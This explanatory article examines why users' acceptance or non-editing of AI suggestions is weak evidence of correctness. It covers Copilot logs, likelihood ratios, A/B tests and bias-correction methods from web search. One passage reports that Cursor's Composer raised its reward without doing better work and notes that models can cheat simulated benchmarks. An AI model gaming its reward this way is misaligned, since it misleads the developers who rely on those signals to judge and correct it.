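# Why accepting an AI suggestion, or leaving it unedited, is weak evidence that it was correct

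## What an assistant records, and what would make it evidence

Acceptance data are software logs of whether people accept, change or ignore an AI assistant's suggestions, such as lines of code or email replies. Developers use these logs to judge how well an assistant works, and some also train models on them. GitHub, which makes the programming assistant Copilot, announced that from April 24, 2026 it would train its models on interaction data from users of its Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out. That data includes the outputs that users accept or modify.

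Both practices treat an acceptance as a sign that the suggestion was good. GitHub tells companies that buy Copilot that a high acceptance rate "indicates that suggestions are relevant and useful", and points them to the trend in that rate to judge whether their developers trust the tool. But a suggestion can be relevant, useful and trusted and still be wrong. Whether an acceptance is evidence of correctness depends on what the log contains and on what the same person does with wrong suggestions.

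### The log of a code completion

When a programmer pauses while typing in an editor, the assistant shows its guess at what comes next as grey "ghost text" after the cursor. Pressing Tab adds the text to the code, and typing something else makes it disappear.

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes what the August 2022 version of Copilot recorded when it offered a programmer a suggestion. Each event produced a row with four entries: the time within the session, the action (shown, accepted or rejected), the prompt that Copilot built from the surrounding code, and the suggestion. Over two weeks, 535 programmers at Microsoft produced 168,807 rows for suggestions shown and 33,523 for acceptances. There was no key for rejecting a suggestion, so Copilot inferred a rejection whenever the programmer kept typing. It therefore recorded the same action for a programmer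 who read the suggestion and spotted a bug as for one who never looked at it.

In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, GitHub's Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) also logged what happened before a suggestion was shown and after it was accepted. They counted each "opportunity", a moment when the software determines that a completion might be appropriate, and checked whether accepted text was still there after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds. Over four weeks, their 2,047 developers averaged 13,085 opportunities, 1,872 suggestions shown, 504 accepted, and 241 still unchanged after ten minutes. The acceptance rate is the number accepted divided by the number shown.

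Tools differ in what they count under that definition. In a proposed interface for Visual Studio Code, Microsoft labels a suggestion "rejected" only when the user explicitly rejects it. Other suggestions that weren't accepted are labeled "ignored", with a flag for whether the user's typing differed from the suggestion. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) counts a cancellation only when the user presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) divides acceptances by acceptances plus rejections instead of by suggestions shown. It also treats any rejection within 0.3 seconds as a blind dismissal, because pilot studies showed that users weren't evaluating suggestions that quickly.

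Tools also differ in what they count as an acceptance. For *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a completion tool called Clover and gave it to students in a first-year programming course. Clover counts an acceptance when the student presses Tab and leaves the text alone, or types the suggestion out by hand. If the student presses Tab and edits the text at once, Clover counts a rejection. The 55 students averaged 17.1 Tab presses where they left the text alone and 17.7 where they edited it at once, so counting every Tab press would give about twice as many acceptances as counting only the unedited ones. In Copilot's chat panel, GitHub counts a click on the Copy button as an acceptance, but not copying the same code with Ctrl+C.

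No version of the log records what the programmer was doing between two time stamps. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), an earlier study by Mozannar's group, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each of 1,096 suggestions, such as checking the suggestion or thinking about new code. The group's model predicted acceptance correctly 61.9% of the time using only what the log contained, and 83.6% of the time with the programmers' labels added. The programmers already knew what they had accepted when they labelled their activity, which may have inflated the second figure. Even so, the large gap suggests that whether someone accepts a suggestion depends heavily on their state of mind as well as on the code in front of them.

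### A draft sent unchanged

Pressing Tab is at least a response to the suggestion. By contrast, when an email assistant drafts a reply and the person sends it unchanged, the software can record only that the sent text matches the draft. The person pressed Send to send an email, and would have pressed it even after rewriting every line, so they never separately approved the draft. They may have read it closely or just glanced at the first sentence.

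Coding agents, which plan a task and edit files by themselves, raise the same difficulty. According to GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics*, Copilot's agent edits files without the user explicitly accepting the changes. A sample record in that documentation has 345 generation events, 2,342 lines added and an acceptance count of zero. Neither that zero nor the lines' continued presence in the file shows whether the programmer approved of them. An analyst who reads a judgement into unedited text is supplying one that the person may never have made.

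### What a person might mean by accepting

When a user explicitly accepts a suggestion, the obvious reading is that they think it is correct. A suggestion is correct if it meets a standard that does not depend on the user's reaction: the code passes its tests, a later examination confirms the diagnosis, or an expert auditor finds no error. If the user's approval were itself the standard, it would be pointless to ask whether approval is evidence of correctness. Independent standards can still be poor. Unit tests, for example, run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they cover only the inputs that someone thought to include. But the result of a test is the same whether or not the user pressed Tab.

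People also accept suggestions because they are useful as a starting point. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) showed experienced programmers code from the models of that time next to a reference solution, and asked how useful each piece would be as a starting point. The programmers rated all but two of the 77 pieces that passed their unit tests at least "somewhat useful". They gave the same rating to 90 of the 213 that failed (42%), so 90 of the 165 pieces they found useful had failed their tests. The sample deliberately included many awkward cases, and today's models fail such tests far less often, so the proportion does not carry over, but the distinction between useful and correct still applies. Usefulness followed the expected effort of fixing the code (a correlation of 0.94) more closely than perceived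 accuracy (0.87). Ziegler and colleagues similarly suggest that a Copilot template a developer can tinker with may be more valuable than a perfectly correct line that saves a few keystrokes.

Mozannar and colleagues note that one can also read an acceptance as preferring the suggestion to no suggestion, which is a low bar. Preference can also lead programmers to reject correct suggestions. In *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of how programmers work with Copilot, one participant immediately rejected an iterative solution because they strongly preferred a recursive one. In a log, that rejection would look the same as one made because the programmer had caught an error.

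People also leave a suggestion unedited when they think it is slightly off but not worth fixing. The wording of a reply may be stiff, or a variable may have a clumsy name, and changing it would take longer than the flaw deserves. Mozannar and colleagues model the time a programmer spends on a suggestion as the time to verify it, plus the time to edit it if the programmer accepts it or to write the code by hand if the programmer rejects it. The model has no separate term for correctness, so an error matters only through the editing time it adds, and an error the programmer never notices adds none.

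All four readings assume that the person judged the suggestion before accepting it, but people often accept first and judge later. Some participants in *Grounded Copilot* accepted a plausible function name and then checked whether the function existed. In *Reading Between the Lines*, programmers who were putting off thinking about a suggestion accepted it with probability 0.98, compared with an average of 0.34 across all states.

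### How far one acceptance should move an estimate

None of this makes acceptance worthless as evidence. A person can accept for mixed reasons and still accept correct suggestions more often than wrong ones, and then each acceptance carries some information. Probability theory has an exact rule for how much. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a suggestion is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong:

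posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a suggestion is correct before anyone looks at what the user did, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the share of correct suggestions the user accepts divided by the share of wrong ones the user accepts.

Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions and 90 of them are correct. The user accepts 95% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio for an acceptance is 0.95 / 0.60, or 1.58. Multiplying this by the prior odds of 9 to 1 gives posterior odds of 14.25 to 1. One acceptance therefore raises the probability that a suggestion is correct only from 90% to 93.4%.

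Acceptance is weak evidence here because the user also accepts 60% of wrong suggestions. Even if the user accepted every correct suggestion, the ratio of the acceptance rate for correct suggestions to the rate for wrong ones would rise only to 1.67, and the probability that an accepted suggestion is correct to just under 94%. Getting from 90% to 99% takes a ratio of 11, which a user who accepts 95% of correct suggestions reaches only by accepting fewer than 9% of wrong ones. A rejection is stronger evidence. Out of 100 suggestions, the user rejects 4.5 correct ones and 4 wrong ones, so a rejection lowers the probability from 90% to 53%. This applies only to suggestions the user actually rejected, and a log that infers rejections from continued typing also includes suggestions that nobody read.

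A ratio of 1 is the bottom of the scale. Ziegler and colleagues imagine a developer whose faulty Tab key accepts 80% of suggestions by accident. The key accepts correct and wrong suggestions at the same rate, so an acceptance doesn't change the odds that a suggestion is correct.

The ratio also depends on what the tool counts. If users catch some errors just after pressing Tab, Clover's rule excludes those errors from the acceptances, while a count of all Tab presses includes them. Clover's rule also excludes correct suggestions that users adapted for a further purpose, so its ratio is not necessarily better.

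Dashboards usually report a single acceptance rate for many suggestions, which makes the difficulty worse. Out of every 100 suggestions, the user in the example accepts 85.5 correct ones and 6 wrong ones, a rate of 91.5%. A hypothetical second assistant that is right only 80% of the time would have the same rate if its user accepted 95% of its correct suggestions and 77.5% of its wrong ones.

| Invented figures, per 100 suggestions | First assistant | Second assistant |
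|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions | 90 | 80 |
| Correct and accepted | 85.5 | 76 |
| Wrong and accepted | 6 | 15.5 |
| Acceptance rate | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Probability that an accepted suggestion is correct | 93.4% | 83.1% |

If a company moved from the first situation to the second, its acceptance rate would stay the same, but the number of wrong suggestions entering its work would rise from 6 to 15.5 per hundred. This can happen because the acceptance rate equals the assistant's accuracy times the share of correct suggestions accepted, plus its error rate times the share of wrong suggestions accepted. That is one equation with three unknowns (accuracy and the two shares), and a larger log only makes the measured acceptance rate more precise. A rising rate is ambiguous too, since it can come from a better assistant or from a user who has stopped checking.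 GitHub's suggestion that the trend reflects trust is reasonable in either case, but the rate doesn't show whether that trust is deserved.

Estimating the missing quantities requires finding out which suggestions were wrong without relying on whether the user accepted them. Dibia and colleagues used unit tests. Hutchison and colleagues planted bad suggestions. For example, a student who needed a counter to go up might see a line that made it go down. They call these lines "inconsistent" with the student's goal rather than wrong, because a student could still turn them into working code later. Planting bad suggestions lets researchers count directly how often people accept them. It is less clear that people treat planted errors the way they treat an assistant's own, which may be harder to notice.

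Researchers and developers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Some think acceptance is good enough for the decisions developers face, such as choosing between two versions of the same tool, because users' habits change little between versions. Others agree that acceptance is biased but think the bias can be estimated and corrected, using either a sample of independently checked suggestions or a model of who sees and accepts what. The most sceptical think acceptance mostly reflects how people check suggestions, so the likelihood ratio varies with skill, hurry and task difficulty, and can be close to 1 where errors do the most harm.

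## The case that acceptance is a good enough measure

People who defend acceptance as a measure argue that it is good enough for comparing versions of a tool, because acceptances are very easy to record and come in huge numbers from people doing their own work. They rarely claim that acceptance proves a particular suggestion correct.

### Evidence from real work

The usual alternative is an offline test, in which a model completes prepared code and a program scores the result. These scores can be too optimistic. Ziegler and colleagues cite IntelliCode, an earlier completion tool for Microsoft's Visual Studio, whose top five suggestions included the correct method call 90% of the time in offline tests but only 70% in real use. Longer completions are even harder to score offline because many different pieces of code could do the same job, whereas a programmer at work at least knows what the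 code is for.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, relies heavily on acceptance as evidence. Its completion model, Tab, runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025) writes in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most other companies train on fixed datasets or pay people to label examples, whereas Cursor also trains Tab on users' acceptances and rejections. Jain argues that a low acceptance rate means "we're showing too many incorrect suggestions", which distracts programmers.

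Tab is designed to predict what the user will do next, so a suggestion can be "incorrect" just because the user had something else in mind. Jain notes that even a model with perfect reasoning would sometimes lack the information to predict this. If "correct" means "what the user was about to do", acceptance comes close to measuring it directly. But acceptance doesn't always match whether the code passes its tests, because a programmer with other plans will reject working code, and one who is about to write a bug may accept a suggestion that completes it.

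Jackson, Trapani and colleagues make a further case for learning from real users in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which is about the model behind Cursor's coding agent. Developers mainly train such models in simulated coding environments, but the engineers point out that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A model that imitates users introduces errors that learning from real users avoids. They also argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, because a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while people trying to get something done are "less forgiving".

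Feedback from real users avoids the error that comes from simulating users, but it can still be a poor guide to correctness because users can only object to problems they notice. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is long enough for someone to complain that a program crashes but often too short for anyone to find a security hole. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher reward means a better model, provided that the reward captures what users want. They describe cases where Composer raised its reward without doing better work, and they run each new version through test suites before releasing it.

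### Comparing two versions

The case for acceptance is much better when a company randomly assigns some users to the current version and others to the new one, a method known as an A/B test. With enough users, both groups will have about the same mix of skill, hurry and task difficulty. If both groups also accept the same share of correct suggestions and the same share of wrong ones, then:

difference in acceptance rate = difference in accuracy × (share of correct suggestions accepted − share of wrong suggestions accepted)

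The invented user from the previous section accepts 95% of correct suggestions and 60% of wrong ones. If the new version is 10 percentage points more accurate, its acceptance rate will be 3.5 points higher. The company doesn't need to know either of the user's rates, because the more accurate version will have the higher acceptance rate as long as users accept correct suggestions more often than wrong ones.

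With enough suggestions, weak evidence about each one can add up to good evidence about a version. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a one-percentage-point difference around an acceptance rate of 30% takes about 34,000 suggestions in each group. The 2,047 developers in Ziegler and colleagues' study together saw about 137,000 suggestions a day. A real comparison needs more than 34,000 per group, because suggestions shown to the same person aren't independent. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* accounts for this by calculating statistical significance per user rather than per suggestion.

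But random assignment only makes the groups of users alike. If the new version's mistakes are harder to spot, its users will accept more of them, and the acceptance rate can rise while accuracy falls.

The acceptance rate can also rise because of how the tool presents its suggestions. Ziegler and colleagues imagine a tool that cuts each suggestion in half and offers the halves one after the other. Suppose users had been accepting 27 out of 100 suggestions. If they accept both halves of those 27 and reject the first half of the other 73, they now accept 54 out of 127, and the rate rises from 27% to 43% even though they accept the same code. The researchers therefore recommend using acceptance to compare small changes to the model, but not as the only criterion of quality, and they warn that it is less valid when the way the tool works changes significantly.

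*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* reports A/B tests at JetBrains, which makes programming editors, of a filter that withheld suggestions users seemed unlikely to accept. The acceptance rate rose by 47% for Java, 33% for Python and 48% for Kotlin, although the model writing the suggestions was the same. The share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%, though these falls were not statistically significant. The tests are good evidence that users accepted a larger share of the suggestions they saw, but not that the model had become better at writing code.

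### GitHub's 2022 study

Much of the confidence in acceptance rates comes from a study by Ziegler and colleagues, who checked whether anything in Copilot's usage logs reflected how productive people felt. In early 2022, GitHub emailed a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's free technical preview, and the researchers matched 2,047 responses to the logs. Respondents rated 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers averaged each person's ratings into a productivity score.

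They then compared the scores with measures from every stage of a suggestion's use, from the opportunity to show it to whether it stayed in the code. They tracked whether suggestions stayed because one that someone accepts and later deletes as wrong wastes the time spent reading and removing it. Of the average developer's 504 accepted suggestions, 329 were unchanged after 30 seconds. A looser count that allowed edits to less than a third of the text gave 434 after 30 seconds and 382 after ten minutes.

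To the researchers' surprise, survival predicted the scores less well than acceptance did:

| Measure for each developer | Correlation with productivity score |
|---|---|
| Accepted, out of those shown | 0.24 |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, out of those shown | 0.23 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds, out of those shown | 0.21 |
| Accepted per hour of activity | 0.21 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes, out of those shown | 0.17 |
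| Accepted characters per hour of activity | 0.16 |
| Shown per hour of activity | 0.11 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds, out of those accepted | 0.06 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes, out of those accepted | 0.00 |

A correlation of 0.24 is not strong. It means that differences in acceptance rate account for about 6% of the variance in people's scores (0.24² ≈ 0.058). If you guessed each developer's score from their acceptance rate, your typical error would be only about 3% smaller than if you guessed the average score for everyone. The calculation covered 1,780 developers, so the link is very unlikely to be a fluke. GitHub's announcement, *Research* (2022), nevertheless described a "strong connection" between usage data and the survey answers, and said that acceptance rate gave the strongest one. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* also cites the study as showing that acceptance "strongly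 correlates" with perceived productivity. Ziegler and colleagues themselves stress how much the correlation leaves unexplained.

The study also provides little evidence about correctness, because it measured how productive people felt and nobody tested the code. The survey item closest to correctness was a statement that code written with Copilot was better than what the respondent would have written without it, which is also an opinion. People can misjudge even their own productivity. The researchers cite an experiment with 25 participants in which Copilot made no measurable difference to how long tasks took, although people liked using it.

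The table therefore doesn't show that acceptance is a better sign of correctness than survival is. If correct code were the main reason people felt productive, we would expect survival to track that feeling at least as well as acceptance does, since programmers delete code that turns out to be wrong. The researchers attribute the result to the value of templates that developers can tinker with.

This result also doesn't show that accepted suggestions are correct. Developers who accept more suggestions tend to feel more productive, but that is a correlation across developers, and it doesn't show that the suggestions a given developer accepts are better than the ones they reject. Someone enthusiastic about Copilot might both accept more suggestions and rate their productivity higher.

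### Differences between people, languages and hours

Ziegler and colleagues also found that users accepted a larger share of suggestions in JavaScript and Python than in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that lets programmers declare what kind of data each variable holds. Programming language explained only 17% of the already weak link between acceptance and how productive users felt. Differences in acceptance accounted for 38% of the variation between languages in how productive their users felt on average.

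Acceptance also varied with time. Users in the United States accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 21.2% during working hours. People might be more relaxed outside work, or personal projects might be easier to help with. When the researchers fitted a statistical model to separate the two explanations, they found that whether a person usually coded at a given time mattered much more than the time itself. Going from a time when someone never codes to one when they always do raised the predicted acceptance rate by 1.9 percentage points, while going from free time to working hours changed it by only 0.1.

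One fixed model wrote all of these suggestions, so improvements to the model can't explain the differences. The study can't rule out that the suggestions were better at some times than at others, since someone coding at an unusual hour may be doing unusual work. But a company whose acceptance rate rises by two points can't conclude that its suggestions have improved unless it knows that the same kinds of people were coding at the same kinds of times.

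More recent research has tried to predict acceptance before the user sees the suggestion. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions made to 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company. Its model predicted the developer's response correctly 97.3% of the time. The model's error rates imply that developers rejected about nine in ten of the suggestions in the test data, so always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, the model was right 92.2% of the time.

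It did this without analyzing the suggested code. Accuracy on the balanced set fell to 88.3% when Jiang and colleagues removed the developer's past acceptance ratio, and to 82.6% when they removed the editor version. They found no significant difference between accepted and rejected suggestions in length, similarity to the preceding code, or time of day.

The 2026 results don't show that every acceptance can be predicted from the person and the setting alone. If it could, a given person in a given setting would treat correct and wrong suggestions the same way, and the likelihood ratio would be 1. The most useful predictor, the editor version, was partly a stand-in for the version of the AI model, and acceptance was higher with older versions. The company said this was because its model had been trained on older data and was falling behind as programming libraries changed. The editor version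 may therefore have partly reflected how good the suggestions were. Jiang and colleagues also point out that the most important factor, whether a suggestion matches what the developer wants, can't be observed in advance.

*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a predictor that works even earlier, before the AI model has written anything, using only signals such as typing speed, pauses and recent acceptances. Given one accepted suggestion and one that wasn't accepted, it ranked the accepted one higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers used it to cancel unpromising requests, the acceptance rate went from 18.4% to 34.2% with no change to the AI model.

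The filter can't have caused all of that rise. At the earlier rate, developers would have accepted about 403 suggestions from the 2,190 requests in the second period. Even if the filter had cancelled only requests that would have ended in rejection, those 403 would be 28% of the 1,422 suggestions that remained. The developers actually accepted 486. Al Awad and colleagues compared one period with a later one instead of assigning people at random, and only nine developers used the tool regularly, so changes in their tasks or habits could account for the rest of the rise.

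Defenders of acceptance can reasonably answer most of these objections when the comparison is between two versions of one product. Random assignment balances people, languages and hours between the versions, and the company can keep its filter the same in both. This doesn't help a manager who compares this year's rate with last year's, or one team's rate with another's.

### How companies use the metric now

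Acceptance remains a common headline figure. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the business data company rolled out Copilot to more than 400 developers, with acceptance rates as its main quantitative measure. Developers accepted 33% of suggestions and 20% of suggested lines, and satisfaction was 72%. The essay *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* objects that the evaluation didn't measure whether the accepted code was correct or secure, and argues that acceptance shows only that code looked plausible enough for someone to press Tab.

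Some companies that build these tools have stopped treating acceptance as their main target. GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that it originally optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the accepted characters that stay in the code. Before a new model reaches users, GitHub checks whether its completions build and pass unit tests, has another AI model score them and asks its own developers to try them. It runs A/B tests last, with acceptance as one of several measures.

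JetBrains ranks acceptance below the share of code that comes from completions. For Composer, Cursor reports how often the agent's edits stay in the code and how often users send a dissatisfied reply. Laura Tacho told LeadDev in *The rise* (2025) that acceptance mattered most when companies were still finding out whether coding assistants were useful. She is an executive at DX, a software measurement company with a commercial interest in the question.

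## The case that acceptance is biased but can be corrected

Some researchers agree that acceptance is a distorted sign of quality, but think developers can measure the distortion and remove it. This view grew out of web search. Search engines learn which results are relevant partly from what people click, but clicks have the same weakness as acceptance, because people choose a result partly for its position and partly because it looks useful.

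### Clicks on reordered results

In *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eye movements of students searching with Google. Their longer account, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), describes two phases. In the first, 34 undergraduates searched for answers to ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. They looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more often.

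This could be because Google usually puts the better result first, or because people trust Google's order. To separate these explanations, the researchers recruited 22 more students and split them into three groups. One group saw Google's normal results, another saw the top two swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse order. None of the students suspected that any results had been rearranged. Separate judges saw the results in random order and ranked them by how promising their descriptions looked.

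In the swapped group, some students clicked on just one of the top two results. These students chose the first result 15 times out of 16 when the judges preferred it, but chose the second only 7 times out of 17 when the judges preferred that one. So relevance affected what students clicked, but many still picked the first result when the second was better, which the researchers call "trust bias". The numbers are small, but the group with normal results showed the same pattern.

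Students who saw the reversed page looked further down the list and clicked lower results, but they also settled for worse ones. On a scale where 1 is the most relevant result on the page, the results they clicked averaged 2.45, compared with 2.10 for students who saw the normal order. A click therefore depends partly on the quality of the other options. By the same logic, someone used to poor suggestions from an AI assistant might accept one they would reject from a better assistant.

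The researchers concluded that clicks are "informative but biased", and are safer to read as comparisons than as absolute judgements. If someone skips the second result and clicks on the third, they probably saw both and preferred the third. In the first phase, preferences inferred this way matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time. Guessing would have matched 50% of the time, and the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Swapping or reversing the results did not significantly change the method's accuracy.

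But a comparison only shows that one option seemed better than another, and both may be wrong. It also requires the person to have seen at least two options, so it is possible with a menu of code completions but not with a single line of ghost text.

### Weighting by the chance of being seen

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) points out another problem with these comparisons. They are only ever used to infer that people prefer a result to ones listed above it, so every preference contradicts the existing order, and a system trained on these preferences tends to reverse its ranking. The paper instead proposes inverse propensity weighting, where a result's "propensity" is the probability that the user looked at it.

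Suppose a coding assistant shows a menu of suggestions. It lists suggestion A at the top 100 times, and users accept it 27 times. It lists suggestion B further down 100 times, and users accept it 12 times. A seems more than twice as good. But suppose that users look at the top of the menu 90% of the time and at B's position only 30% of the time. The correction has three steps:

1. Assume that users accept a suggestion only if they look at it and want it. The acceptance rate is then the share of users who look, times the share who want the suggestion.
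2. Divide each acceptance rate by the share who look. For A, 27% / 90% = 30%. For B, 12% / 30% = 40%.
3. When training a model, apply the same correction to each acceptance. An acceptance of A counts as 1 / 0.9, or 1.11, and an acceptance of B counts as 1 / 0.3, or 3.33. The extra weight stands in for people who would have wanted the suggestion but never looked at it.

After the correction, B ranks higher. The method also uses only acceptances, so nobody has to decide whether an ignored suggestion was bad or just unread.

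The hard part is estimating how often people look at each position. Joachims and his co-authors do this by swapping the top result with one at a randomly chosen position. Only the result's position changes, so if it gets 20% of clicks at the top and 5% in tenth place, people are about a quarter as likely to look at tenth place as at the top. These ratios are enough, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which result ranks higher.

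They tried this on a working search engine for scientific articles. After a week of swaps, they estimated that people looked at the least-seen positions about 12% as often as at the top one. They then trained a new ranking on 21 days of weighted clicks. To test it, they mixed its results with another ranking's in a single list and counted which ranking's results got more clicks. The new ranking won 87 searches, lost 48 and tied 83 against the engine's hand-tuned ranking. It also beat a ranking trained on the same clicks without weights, by 95 to 60 with 102 ties. This is good evidence that users preferred the weighted ranking, but the test counted clicks, so it isn't an independent check of relevance.

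The simulations used documents that human judges had already rated, so the results could be compared with those ratings. As the number of simulated clicks grew, the weighted method came close to a ranking trained directly on the ratings. The unweighted method barely improved, because more clicks reduce random error but not the bias.

The estimates of how often people look don't have to be perfect, but underestimates can greatly inflate the corrected figures. If users really look at B 30% of the time and the developer estimates 15%, the corrected figure for B is 80% instead of 40%. An estimate of 10% would give an impossible 120%. Joachims and colleagues found that underestimating small probabilities did more harm than overestimating them, and they suggest capping the largest weights.

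Their method also tolerates some mistaken clicks. It still identifies the better ranking if people click on a fixed share of the irrelevant results they look at, wherever those results appear, and on a larger share of the relevant ones. For the same reason, the more accurate of two assistants gets the higher acceptance rate when users treat both alike. But the eye-tracking experiments suggest that the share of mistaken clicks is higher at the top of the list.

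### Adding trust to the model

Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, show that propensity weighting can't remove this trust bias. They use a model in which people who look at a result may click on it even if it is irrelevant, and are more likely to do so near the top:

share clicked = share who look × (relevance × click rate if relevant + (1 − relevance) × click rate if irrelevant)

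Here "relevance" is the probability that the result is relevant to the searcher, and both click rates include only people who have looked at the result.

In the high-trust version of the simulations, people who look at an irrelevant result click on it 65% of the time when it is in first place and 32.5% of the time when it is in second. For relevant results, the rates are 98% and 97%. Suppose everyone looks at both results, and the first is relevant to nobody while the second is relevant to half of the people searching. The first gets clicks from 65% of people and the second from 64.75% (half of 97% plus half of 32.5%). Weighting clicks by the chance of looking leaves the results almost tied, because everyone looked at both.

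Weighting fails because position bias removes clicks, while trust bias adds mistaken ones. Multiplying can make up for clicks that are missing in a known proportion, but it can't take away clicks that shouldn't be there. The right multiplier would depend on how relevant the result is, which is what the developer is trying to find out. Vardasbi and colleagues therefore subtract the expected mistaken clicks before dividing. When everyone looks, their correction is:

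relevance = (share clicked − click rate if irrelevant) / (click rate if relevant − click rate if irrelevant)

This gives 0% for the first result and 50% for the second, as it should.

The same formula can recover the share of suggestions that were correct from the acceptance rate, if "relevant" is replaced with "correct". The two invented assistants described earlier both had an acceptance rate of 91.5%, although one was right 90% of the time and the other 80%. Users of the first accepted 95% of correct suggestions and 60% of wrong ones, so the formula gives (91.5 − 60) / (95 − 60), or 90%. Users of the second accepted 95% of correct suggestions and 77.5% of wrong ones, so it gives (91.5 − 77.5) / (95 − 77.5), or 80%.

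The correction fails if users accept correct and wrong suggestions at the same rate, because the formula then divides by zero. The likelihood ratio in this case is 1, and Vardasbi and colleagues say there is nothing to learn from the clicks.

The formula also becomes less reliable as users get worse at catching wrong suggestions, because the two acceptance rates move closer together. For the first assistant, a one-point error in the measured acceptance rate changes the estimated accuracy by about 3 points. If users accepted 95% of correct suggestions and 90% of wrong ones, the same error would change it by 20 points.

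### What a correction requires

A developer who wants to correct acceptance data needs to know how likely each suggestion was to appear and how likely the user was to look at it. The software can record the chance of appearing, but estimating the chance of looking takes an experiment, such as swapping the positions of suggestions, and a single line of ghost text has no other position to swap with. The chance of looking must also depend only on things the log records. If programmers read suggestions more carefully when the code handles payments, and the log doesn't identify that code, the correction will use the wrong weights.

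Reweighting also requires that every kind of suggestion have some chance of being shown. If an assistant shows one kind 1 time in 20, each acceptance of it can be weighted 20 times, but a kind that is never shown has no acceptances to reweight.

Finally, the model of the user has to be accurate and stay accurate. *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2021) shows that inaccurate estimates of users' habits leave the subtract-and-divide method biased. These habits can be hard to estimate from real logs. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) reports that several standard methods, applied to a search engine's clicks, failed to find that people look less at lower results. The paper suggests that invalid clicks and other biases were mixed in with the effect of position. It instead uses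 fixed weights based on the share of clicks at each position, ranging from 1 at the top to 2.51 in tenth place. But those shares are also affected by search engines usually putting better results first, a problem the swap experiment avoids.

Finding out how often users accept wrong suggestions is even harder. Vardasbi and colleagues estimate the equivalent rates from clicks alone. They estimate which results are relevant, use those estimates to work out how people click, and then repeat both steps. They assume that the rate of mistaken clicks can vary with a result's position but not from one result to another, so their procedure will tend to count a wrong answer as relevant if it looks convincing wherever it appears.

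The developer could instead ask experts to audit a random sample of suggestions, but that audit would already measure the assistant's accuracy. The correction only adds a way to track accuracy later without another audit, and it works only while users keep the same habits. If a company audited the first invented assistant and conditions then changed to those of the second, the formula would still give 90%, although accuracy had fallen to 80%.

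### Learning from what people change

Another way to correct for the bias is to look at what people change. In a log of acceptances, a corrected drug dose and a friendlier greeting count as the same event, but the edited text shows the difference.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes CIPHER, a method that infers users' preferences from their edits. When a user edits a draft, a language model writes a short description of a preference that would explain the edit, such as "bullet points". CIPHER stores the description with a record of the task. When a similar task comes up, it retrieves the description and adds it to the assistant's instructions. The underlying model doesn't change, and users can read and correct what the system has inferred about them.

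The researchers tested CIPHER on summaries and emails, with 200 rounds of each. Its drafts needed less editing than those from the other methods tested. However, the "user" was GPT-4, which had hidden preferences, such as an informal tone for emails to friends. GPT-4 first checked whether a draft met the relevant preference, and left the draft unedited only if it did.

CIPHER treats a draft with little or no editing as confirmation that it used the right preference. That was reasonable in the experiment, where the simulated user checked every draft. But a real person may leave a draft alone because they are in a hurry, and CIPHER would then store a preference that nobody confirmed.

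Later work uses edits to retrain the model itself. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes several ways to do this, such as training the model to imitate the edited text or to prefer it to the model's original draft. The paper allows that the people who made the edits may want different things from later users, but its tests also use simulated users.

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied clinicians' edits to medical notes that an AI product had drafted from recordings of 30,000 patient visits. (Several of the researchers work for Abridge, which develops such software.) They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that nothing in the model's input supports. For example, a clinician might add a lab result that the model never had access to. The addition may well be true, but a model trained to produce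 it from the same input would have to make up lab results.

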